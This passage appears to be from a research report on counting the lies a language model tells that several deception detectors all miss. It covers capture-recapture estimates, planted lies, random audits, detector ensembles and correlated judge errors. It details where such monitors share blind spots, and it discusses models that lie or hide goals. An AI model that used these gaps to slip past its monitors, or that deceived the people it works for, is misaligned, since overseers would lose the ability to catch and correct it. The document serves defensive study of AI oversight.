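In other tests, Theodoro simulated the loss of records and found several ways to make the method fail. Nothing in the estimates themselves showed that it had failed.

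| Problem | Intervals containing the true count | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, not by an exact ID (two environments) | 89% and 40% | 95% and 95% |
| A tool that ran many actions at once, which no log listed separately | 76% | 95% |
| Logs losing a fifth more of the actions that the end state couldn't show | 19% | 95% |
| Logs losing 12 actions in a row | 56% | 95% |

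Theodoro concludes that the method needs six conditions, which a developer has to check by examining how the system works:

1. No single trusted counter numbers every action. If one does, there is no need for an estimate.
2. Records of the same action have an exact link.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others.
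5. That record shows the actions that the other logs lost together as often as it shows the rest.
6. The confidence interval allows for losses in blocks.

Some of these carry over easily to lie detectors. Numbering the statements links the two detectors' results exactly, and resampling whole prompts allows for lies that come in groups. The third means both detectors must score everything the model writes, including messages to tools and other agents. For the fourth, a developer with two probes could add a judge.

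The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. The judge would have to catch the lies that both probes miss as often as it catches other lies, even though some lies are probably hard for both the judge and the probes. In Theodoro's runs, the odds ratio that would have made the estimate exact had a median of 1.04, and in half the runs it was between 0.83 and 1.29. In the 1,000-lie example it is 5. A developer who could justify a limit on the odds ratio could report a range instead of a single estimate. For example, values from 1 to 5 give between 40 and 200 joint misses.

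### Lessons from software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document. Document inspection is closer to lie detection than lost log records are, because inspectors tend to miss the same subtle defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested six estimators on the results of NASA professionals who inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They grouped the inspectors into teams of two to six and combined each team's results.

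The estimates were generally too low. With two inspectors, three estimators had median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. Some of the others had smaller median errors but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high. Briand and colleagues found no estimator accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and they recommend the jackknife for four or more. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), reports that most evaluations led to the same recommendation, but the field needed more experience using these methods in practice.

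Briand and colleagues also tried to correct each estimate using the median error on the other documents. This improved the average, but the worst underestimates stayed too low, and estimates that had been nearly right became too high. A developer who calibrates on a benchmark of lies could have the same problem. In the main example, the two-list formula is exactly right for instructed lies, so a developer whose benchmark contained only those would see no need to correct it.

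An inaccurate estimate can still help with a decision. In simulations of two-person inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that using one version of the formula to decide whether to reinspect a document led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. If two detectors tend to miss the same lies, a developer can treat the two-list estimate as a rough minimum. An estimate of 40 joint misses may then be reason enough to investigate, but an estimate near zero doesn't rule out many joint misses.

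### Planting known lies

The developer can also plant known lies and count how many the detectors catch, which doesn't rely on overlap. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software engineering to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects. Suppose the developer plants 200 lies and the detectors together catch 160 of them, or 80%. If real lies are equally hard to catch, the 800 real lies that the detectors caught imply a total of 1,000. From sampling error alone, that total could plausibly range from about 935 to 1,075.

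But planted cases are often easier to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same judge scored 0.939 on errors that researchers inserted into clinical notes and 0.827 on errors that physicians curated. For lies, the difference could be much larger. In the main example, both detectors miss only 2 of the 500 instructed lies. A developer who planted only instructed lies would therefore expect the detectors to catch 99.6% of all lies between them, and would estimate three joint misses instead of 200. That estimate is even further from the truth than the capture-recapture estimate.

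Planted errors can still reveal a specific weakness in a detector. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested three ways of checking medical agents on 416 planted faults. A benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught 71%, and a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%. Together, the three methods caught all 416 faults.

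The grader's weakness also appeared in ordinary runs. Among 587 runs that it had accepted, the rule-based checker found nine in which the agent had rightly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result to justify this. The 416 planted faults produced no joint misses, but that result is less informative about ordinary runs. Even if those faults were a random sample of all faults of the same kinds, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 0.7%, and the test can't limit the rate for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

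The way a developer plants a lie also matters. Pasting a false sentence into a transcript is a reasonable test for a judge but may not be for a probe, because the model's activations may differ when it processes someone else's sentence and when it produces a lie itself. The developer should get the model to produce the lies, and include models trained to hide something as well as models told to lie.

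### Reviewing unflagged statements at random

A random audit can find kinds of lie that nobody thought to plant. It also solves the problem of dependence, because a lie's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on how hard it is to detect. Suppose a random sample of all statements contains 25 lies, and the detectors had flagged 20 of them. This suggests that the detectors catch 80% of lies, however much their misses overlap. Reviewing only unflagged statements takes less work, because the developer has already checked the flagged ones.

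Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, found many joint misses this way. Four language models searched 15,600 annual reports by American companies for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum debt ratio. Two other models then read in full 220 sampled reports in which all four had found nothing, and they found a limit in 16. After weighting the sample and including 50 misses already known from another test, Gun estimates that 5.2% of the unanimous negatives were wrong, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 9.2%. In about one in eight of the reports that contained a limit, none of the four models had found it.

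A statistical model that used only the four models' answers did not reveal this. It estimated that about 25% of reports contained a limit, while the full readings found one in about 31%. It also gave each unanimous negative less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules that the four models shared. In one case, all four models had found the right number, but the software that checked their quotations rejected them because the sentence ran across a page break. Detectors could share misses for similar reasons, for example if the same software truncates long transcripts before any detector reads them.

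Lies may be far rarer than Gun's misses, so an audit may need a very large sample. Suppose the model makes a million statements, including the 1,000 lies, and each detector falsely flags about 1% of the honest ones. About 980,000 statements remain unflagged, and 200 of them, or about one in 4,900, are lies.

| Unflagged statements reviewed | Lies found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
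| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 4,900 | 1 | 37% |
| 14,700 | 3 | 5% |
| 122,500 | 25 | Almost zero |

Finding no lies in 1,000 statements is therefore very weak evidence that few lies were missed by every detector. Finding none in 14,700 would make it unlikely that there were more than about 200 such lies. Even after reviewing 122,500 statements, the estimate of their number would typically fall between 120 and 280.

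The developer can save work by reviewing a larger share of the statements that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 49,000 highest-scoring unflagged statements contain 150 of the missed lies, and the other 931,000 contain 50. Reviewing 4,900 of the first group would find about 15 lies. Each counts as ten because the developer reviewed a tenth of the group, so the estimate for that group is about 150. Reviewing 4,900 of the others would most likely find no lies, and if it found one, the estimate for that group would be 190. This design is efficient for estimating near misses but provides little information about lies that both detectors confidently score as honest, which may matter most.

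Such weighting works only if the developer knows each statement's chance of being selected for the audit. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends such audits because a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it evaluates, so they may not hold for another agent. For the same reason, a developer would need a new audit after retraining the model.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when lies are rare. If they wrongly call one in 1,000 honest statements a lie, 14,700 reviews will produce about 15 false reports and only three real ones, so someone has to check each report again. Gun saw a similar problem in a separate test, after examining 11 documents where twelve models agreed on an answer and one of the readers disagreed. The reader was wrong about seven, the models were wrong about two, and the other two were unclear.

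If reviewers recognise only half of the lies they see, the audit will find only half of the joint misses. Reviewers can check a claim about a test result against the logs, but they may have no way to check what a model says about its own goals. Developers can better test detectors on lies about goals by using a model they have trained to hide a particular goal, because they know what that model is hiding.

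## Whether combining detectors from different stages closes the gaps

Running an old detector alongside a new one, with both thresholds unchanged, catches every lie the new one catches and perhaps more. It also raises more false alarms, and loosening the new detector's threshold might catch most of the same lies. The closest experiments combined AI judges, image classifiers, or probes at several layers of one model, not deception detectors from different stages of training. Panels of AI judges gained much less than their size would suggest, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

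### What a second detector costs in false alarms

In the main example, the old detector catches 600 lies, the new one catches 700, and flagging every statement that either one flags catches 800. If each detector falsely flags 1% of honest statements, the pair falsely flags between 1% (if they always flag the same ones) and 2% (if they never do). In the earlier figures, each detector raises 90 false alarms on 9,000 honest statements and they share ten, so the pair raises 170, or 1.9%.

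A fair comparison therefore sets the two detectors together against the new detector alone at a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Suppose that looser threshold lets the new detector catch 780 lies, 80 more than before. Adding the old detector instead catches 100 more, so its advantage is 20 lies. On a million honest statements, either choice produces up to 10,000 extra false alarms.

The developer can instead hold the total at 1% by making each detector stricter. If false alarms from different detectors rarely coincide, each of *k* detectors gets a rate of about 1%/*k*. Suppose only one of them can recognise a certain kind of lie, and its scores for those lies average 3 standard deviations above its scores for honest statements, as in the idealised probe from earlier:

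| Detectors sharing a 1% budget | False-alarm rate of each | Recall of the one that recognises the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 46% |

A developer who kept ten generations this way would lose more than a third of what the best one catches alone.

Splitting the allowed false alarms equally between the two detectors is rarely best. If the old detector gives very high scores to the lies that only it catches, it can still be useful with a strict threshold. Suppose the new detector catches 776 lies at a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, and the old one catches 40 of the remaining lies at 0.1%. Together they catch 816 lies, 36 more than the new detector alone catches at 2%.

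A frozen detector can also use up the whole false-alarm budget after a model update. If its false-alarm rate rose to 15%, as happened to one harmful-prompt probe described earlier, the pair's rate would be at least 15%, however good the other detector was. The developer therefore has to reset every threshold in the ensemble after each update.

### Rules for combining scores

To flag a statement when any detector fires, a developer needs only a threshold for each detector. Taking the maximum score gives the same flags if the developer first puts the scores on a common scale, for example by replacing each score with the share of honest statements that score lower. Otherwise, if a judge scores from 0 to 10 and a probe scores from 0 to 1, the maximum would nearly always be the judge's score.

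Averaging also needs a common scale, but it misses different lies. The table compares the rules for two idealised detectors, A and B, under the same assumptions as the earlier example of averaging in a reversed detector. Every threshold is set to give a total false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Separation of A and B | A alone | Either fires | Average | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 37% | 49% | 69% | 69% |
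| 3 and 0 | 75% | 67% | 42% | 75% |
| 3 and −1 | 75% | 66% | 18% | 80% |

Averaging does well in the first row because both detectors respond to the lie, but often too weakly to flag it alone. In the other rows, only A detects the lie, and B lowers the average, as before. If the developer flags when either detector fires, B can't cancel A's detection, but A needs a slightly stricter threshold.

Learned weights do at least as well as either A or the average in every row, but learning them requires labelled lies. In this idealised case, the best weights are proportional to the separations, so B gets no weight in the second row and a negative weight in the third. The weights may suit only the lies in the labelled set. If the model starts telling lies that B detects and A doesn't, the weights from the second row catch 1% of them, while an ordinary average catches 42% and flagging when either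 detector fires catches 67%.

An average is also vulnerable to a judge that fails completely. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels of language models that score the quality of replies. The software recorded zeros when it couldn't read a judge's output, which happened with up to 33% of one small judge's outputs in one benchmark. The paper recommends replacing the average with the geometric median, which is the ordinary median when each judge gives a single score. When the judges worked normally, this raised the error by at most 6.4%.

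Taking the median of three detectors' scores has a serious drawback for lie detection, because the median discards any score far from the other two, even if that score is right. If a developer kept an old detector because it alone catches a certain kind of lie, the median discards its score on those lies.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues combined deception probes from six layers of the same model. They converted each probe's scores to numbers between 0 and 1, took the difference between the scores for the two answers to the follow-up question, and averaged the six differences. They would have dropped any layer whose probe barely learned to distinguish lies in training, but all six passed.

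On the agents built from the largest model, Kimi K3, the average of six linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, and the average of six small neural networks had 0.94. Two probes trained on all six layers together each reached 0.98. On the other larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other. A detector trained on several sources of information can therefore beat an average of detectors that each used only one, though these designs also differed in how many tokens they used. The comparison doesn't show how much averaging improved on the best single-layer detector.

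### Choosing one detector or running them in sequence

A developer can also choose a specialized detector for each context instead of combining scores, such as one for reports of test results and another for questions about the model's goals. Only one detector then checks each statement, so the total false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The developer has to identify the context without knowing whether the statement is a lie. The gains reported earlier from choosing the best probe in hindsight are therefore an upper limit on what this method can achieve.

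Suppose detector A catches 75% of one kind of lie and 1% of another, and detector B does the reverse. Flagging whenever either detector fires catches about 67% of both kinds at a total false-alarm rate of 1%. Sending each lie to only one detector does better only if at least 89% of the lies go to the right one.

Choosing by context can also discard a useful old detector. In the earlier breakdown, the new detector has higher recall on both kinds of lie, so the developer would never use the old one, even though it catches 23 instructed lies and 77 concealed-goal lies that the new one misses.

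To save money, a cascade screens everything with a cheap detector and runs an expensive one only on what the first flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a system at Anthropic to block harmful requests, not lies. The first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a second one that cost roughly three times as much to run. Together with a cheaper second stage and other improvements, this cut the cost to less than a fifth of their earlier single classifier's.

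In their final system, a linear probe screened all traffic, and a second stage combined a probe with a separate fine-tuned classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The researchers report that probes and classifiers seemed to pick up different signals, so combining them could give better protection than either alone. This is encouraging for developers who want to add a different kind of detector, but it is little evidence that adding an older version of the same kind would help.

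A cascade flags a statement only if both stages do. In the main example, requiring both detectors to fire at their original thresholds would catch 500 lies and raise ten false alarms on 9,000 honest statements. Loosening the first stage helps, but if the old detector made the final decision at its original threshold, the cascade could catch at most the 600 lies that the old detector catches alone. A cascade therefore makes it practical to use a detector that needs a lot of compute, but it can't catch lies that the first stage misses.

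### How many independent votes a panel is worth

How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the detectors' errors are correlated. Suppose *k* detectors have errors with the same variance *σ*², and each pair of errors has correlation *r*.

1. The variance of the sum of their errors has *k* terms of *σ*², one for each detector, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *rσ*², one for each ordered pair.
2. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average, *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.
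3. If *n* detectors had independent errors, the variance of their average would be *σ*²/*n*.
4. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, *n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*, so adding more detectors with the same correlation can never get past that ceiling.

| Average correlation | 3 detectors | 9 detectors | 13 detectors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
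| 0 | 3 | 9 | 13 | None |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.49 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the old and new detectors in the main example, phi on the lies is 0.36, so the two are worth about 1.5 votes.

Averaging *k* independent, equally good detectors multiplies their separation by the square root of *k*. Nine such detectors, each with a separation of 2, would have a combined separation of 6 and catch practically every lie at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the detectors had a correlation of 0.391, their combined separation would be 2.95 and they would catch 73% of lies, about twice the 37% that one catches alone. Correlated detectors can therefore be worth combining if they are equally good.

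The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31.

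All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items they all got wrong would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, they also gave the same wrong answer.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tasks, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% to the judge's 84.2% on one and 88.7% to 91.2% on the other. A developer needs labelled examples to find the best judge, but could use the same examples to check whether the panel is worth running.

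Changing the voting rule hardly helped. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%, probably because it can't distinguish shared mistakes from correct agreement. Across four tasks, the best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel's score and what independent judges would have achieved.

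Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. When Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, so ambiguity explains only a little of the problem. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

The effective number of votes describes how much an average improves, so it doesn't predict how often all the judges miss the same item. The judges were wrong 32.5% of the time on average. If the panel behaved like 2.18 independent judges, all of them would be wrong together on about 86 of the 1,000 items, but the actual number was 51. A developer who plans to flag a statement when any detector fires should count these joint misses directly.

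Acharya and colleagues found a similar ceiling for 13 open-weight judges that scored replies on three benchmarks. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on the third, which imply ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 votes. As the panel grew from one judge to four, the error fell sharply up to three judges and then levelled off.

These ceilings are probably too low, because they come from correlations between scores rather than between errors. Two perfect judges would give the same scores, so the formula would count them as one vote even though they made no mistakes. The researchers also measured how often both judges in a pair came close to the reference score. The resulting correlations were between 0.45 and 0.53, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 votes and again puts the ceiling at around two votes.

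Choosing detectors for their low average correlation isn't a reliable way to build a better ensemble either. Jha (2026) found in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that average correlation barely predicted how much a pair of monitors improved on its better member.

### Why newer models may share more mistakes

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and four choices per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten choices, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

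Two models from the same company agreed only two to seven percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, architecture and size. If the same is true of deception judges, two new judges may have more similar blind spots than two old ones.

These percentages are agreement rates among shared errors, so they don't measure how often two detectors miss the same lie. That frequency is what matters for lie detection, because two detectors that both miss a lie have both called it honest and therefore always agree.

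The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing the "either fires" rule. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants, each using a randomly chosen language model, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but in the simulation about 20% received none. Some of these rejections may have been correct because the applicants suited the job badly, but the result shows how little an extra model can add when all the models rank the same people low.

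*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity between models, adjusting for accuracy. Its measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa but can also use the models' probabilities.

CAPA's observed agreement is the chance that two random answers would match if one were drawn from each model's probabilities over the possible answers. The expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. With yes-or-no flags, CAPA equals kappa, so it is 0.35 for the two detectors in the main example.

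Probabilities add information near the threshold. If one detector gives a statement a 51% chance of being a lie and another gives it 49%, their flags disagree at a 50% threshold, but the observed agreement calculated from the probabilities is 0.50. If they give 99% and 51%, their flags agree, but the observed agreement is 0.51. A developer can use this probability-based measure only if the scores are real probabilities, and a probe's raw scores aren't.

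Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine language-model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A judge that closely resembles the model it monitors might therefore be too lenient. The researchers didn't test this on lies, but the possibility is a reason to include at least one detector that isn't a language model reading the transcript.

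### Snapshots and classifiers for changing data

Saved copies of a classifier from one training run tend to be more alike than classifiers trained from separate random starts. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) showed this in *Deep Ensembles* with image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. They tested groups of five classifiers on pictures of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. The divergence between the classifiers' probabilities, which is zero when they all match, was 0.384 for separate starts and 0.153 for a single run.

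Classifiers from a single training run varied less than classifiers trained from separate starts, even when the learning rate was raised and lowered in cycles to increase variety. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) similarly describes snapshot ensembles as typically worse than standard ones, partly because all the snapshots share a starting point.

This applies most directly to a neural network detector that the developer keeps training as new lies come in. Saved copies of that detector may add less than a detector trained from scratch on the same examples. But Fort and colleagues used the same training data throughout each run, while successive generations of a lie detector usually learn from different examples, so those generations could differ more than these snapshots did.

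The initial weights hardly matter for a logistic-regression probe, so two generations of probes differ only because their training examples, training recipes or model checkpoints differ. Experiments on image classifiers can't settle whether probes fitted to two checkpoints from one training run are more alike than probes fitted to two unrelated models.

Researchers who study changing data streams have a more direct reason to keep old classifiers, because old conditions can return. *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (Abassi, 2019) describes a method that weights each classifier inversely to its expected error on current data. A classifier that learned patterns that contradict the current data gets a weight near zero. If the developer keeps it, it can regain its weight when data like its training data returns.

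This method's weights depend on up-to-date labels, but a developer rarely learns about lies that every heavily weighted detector missed. Suppose training removes all the lies that the old detector catches, and its weight falls to zero. If a later update brings those lies back, the new detector still misses some of them, and without labels for those the old detector may never regain its weight. Giving the old detector a small fixed share of the false-alarm budget would be safer, because it would stay active even when it seems useless.

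Abassi also reports that, when training a new classifier, researchers should choose which old data to keep by its similarity to the current data rather than by its age. Adding the old detector's training examples to the new detector's is therefore another way to preserve what the old one learned. A single detector trained on both sets needs only one false-alarm budget, although it may not learn everything the old one did.

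### A retention test

To decide whether to keep an old detector, a developer can measure how much recall it adds at a fixed total false-alarm rate:

1. Choose the total rate, such as 1% or 2%, and collect fresh honest statements and lies from the current checkpoint. Divide them into a tuning set and a test set, keeping statements from the same prompt together.
2. On the tuning set, find the threshold that gives the new detector alone the chosen rate. Then tune the pair to the same total rate, trying several combination rules and ways of splitting the budget.
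3. On the test set, count the lies that the new detector catches alone and that the pair catches, and check both false-alarm rates.
4. With the same thresholds, repeat the count on stored lies from earlier checkpoints.
5. Do all of this again with a second copy of the new detector, trained on a different sample of examples, in place of the old one.

A separate test set is needed because one way to split the budget is to give all of it to the new detector. On the tuning set, the pair with the best split therefore can't do worse than the new detector alone, and will usually look slightly better by luck. The second copy shows how much any extra detector would add, whatever its age.

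Suppose the test gives these results for 1,000 fresh lies and 1,000 stored ones, at a total rate of 2%:

| | New detector alone | With the old detector | With a second copy of the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh lies | 780 | 800 | 792 |
| Stored lies | 640 | 760 | 655 |

Adding the old detector catches 20 more fresh lies and 120 more stored ones, while adding a second copy of the new detector catches 12 and 15 more. The old detector is therefore mainly useful if old lies return. If a share *q* of future lies resembles the stored ones, keeping it adds 2(1 − *q*) + 12*q* percentage points of recall, which is two points if none do, three if a tenth do, and seven if half do.

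The developer should leave out any stored lies that the old detector was trained on and check that the current model still believes the rest are false. If the collection consists of lies that the old detector flagged, the detector will catch nearly all of them again, and the test will greatly exaggerate its value. Lies found through random audits, or told by models trained to hide something the developer already knows, give a fairer result.

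A gain of 20 fresh lies could also be due to chance. Suppose that, at the 2% rate, the pair catches 70 lies that the new detector alone misses, but misses 50 that the new detector catches. By McNemar's test, that difference is only 1.8 standard deviations from zero. With 4,000 lies and the same proportions, it would be 3.7, or less if many of the lies share a prompt.

The developer can also test a new detector trained on both the old and new examples. If it catches about 760 of the stored lies by itself and does as well as the pair on the fresh ones, the old detector is no longer worth keeping, except for its training examples.
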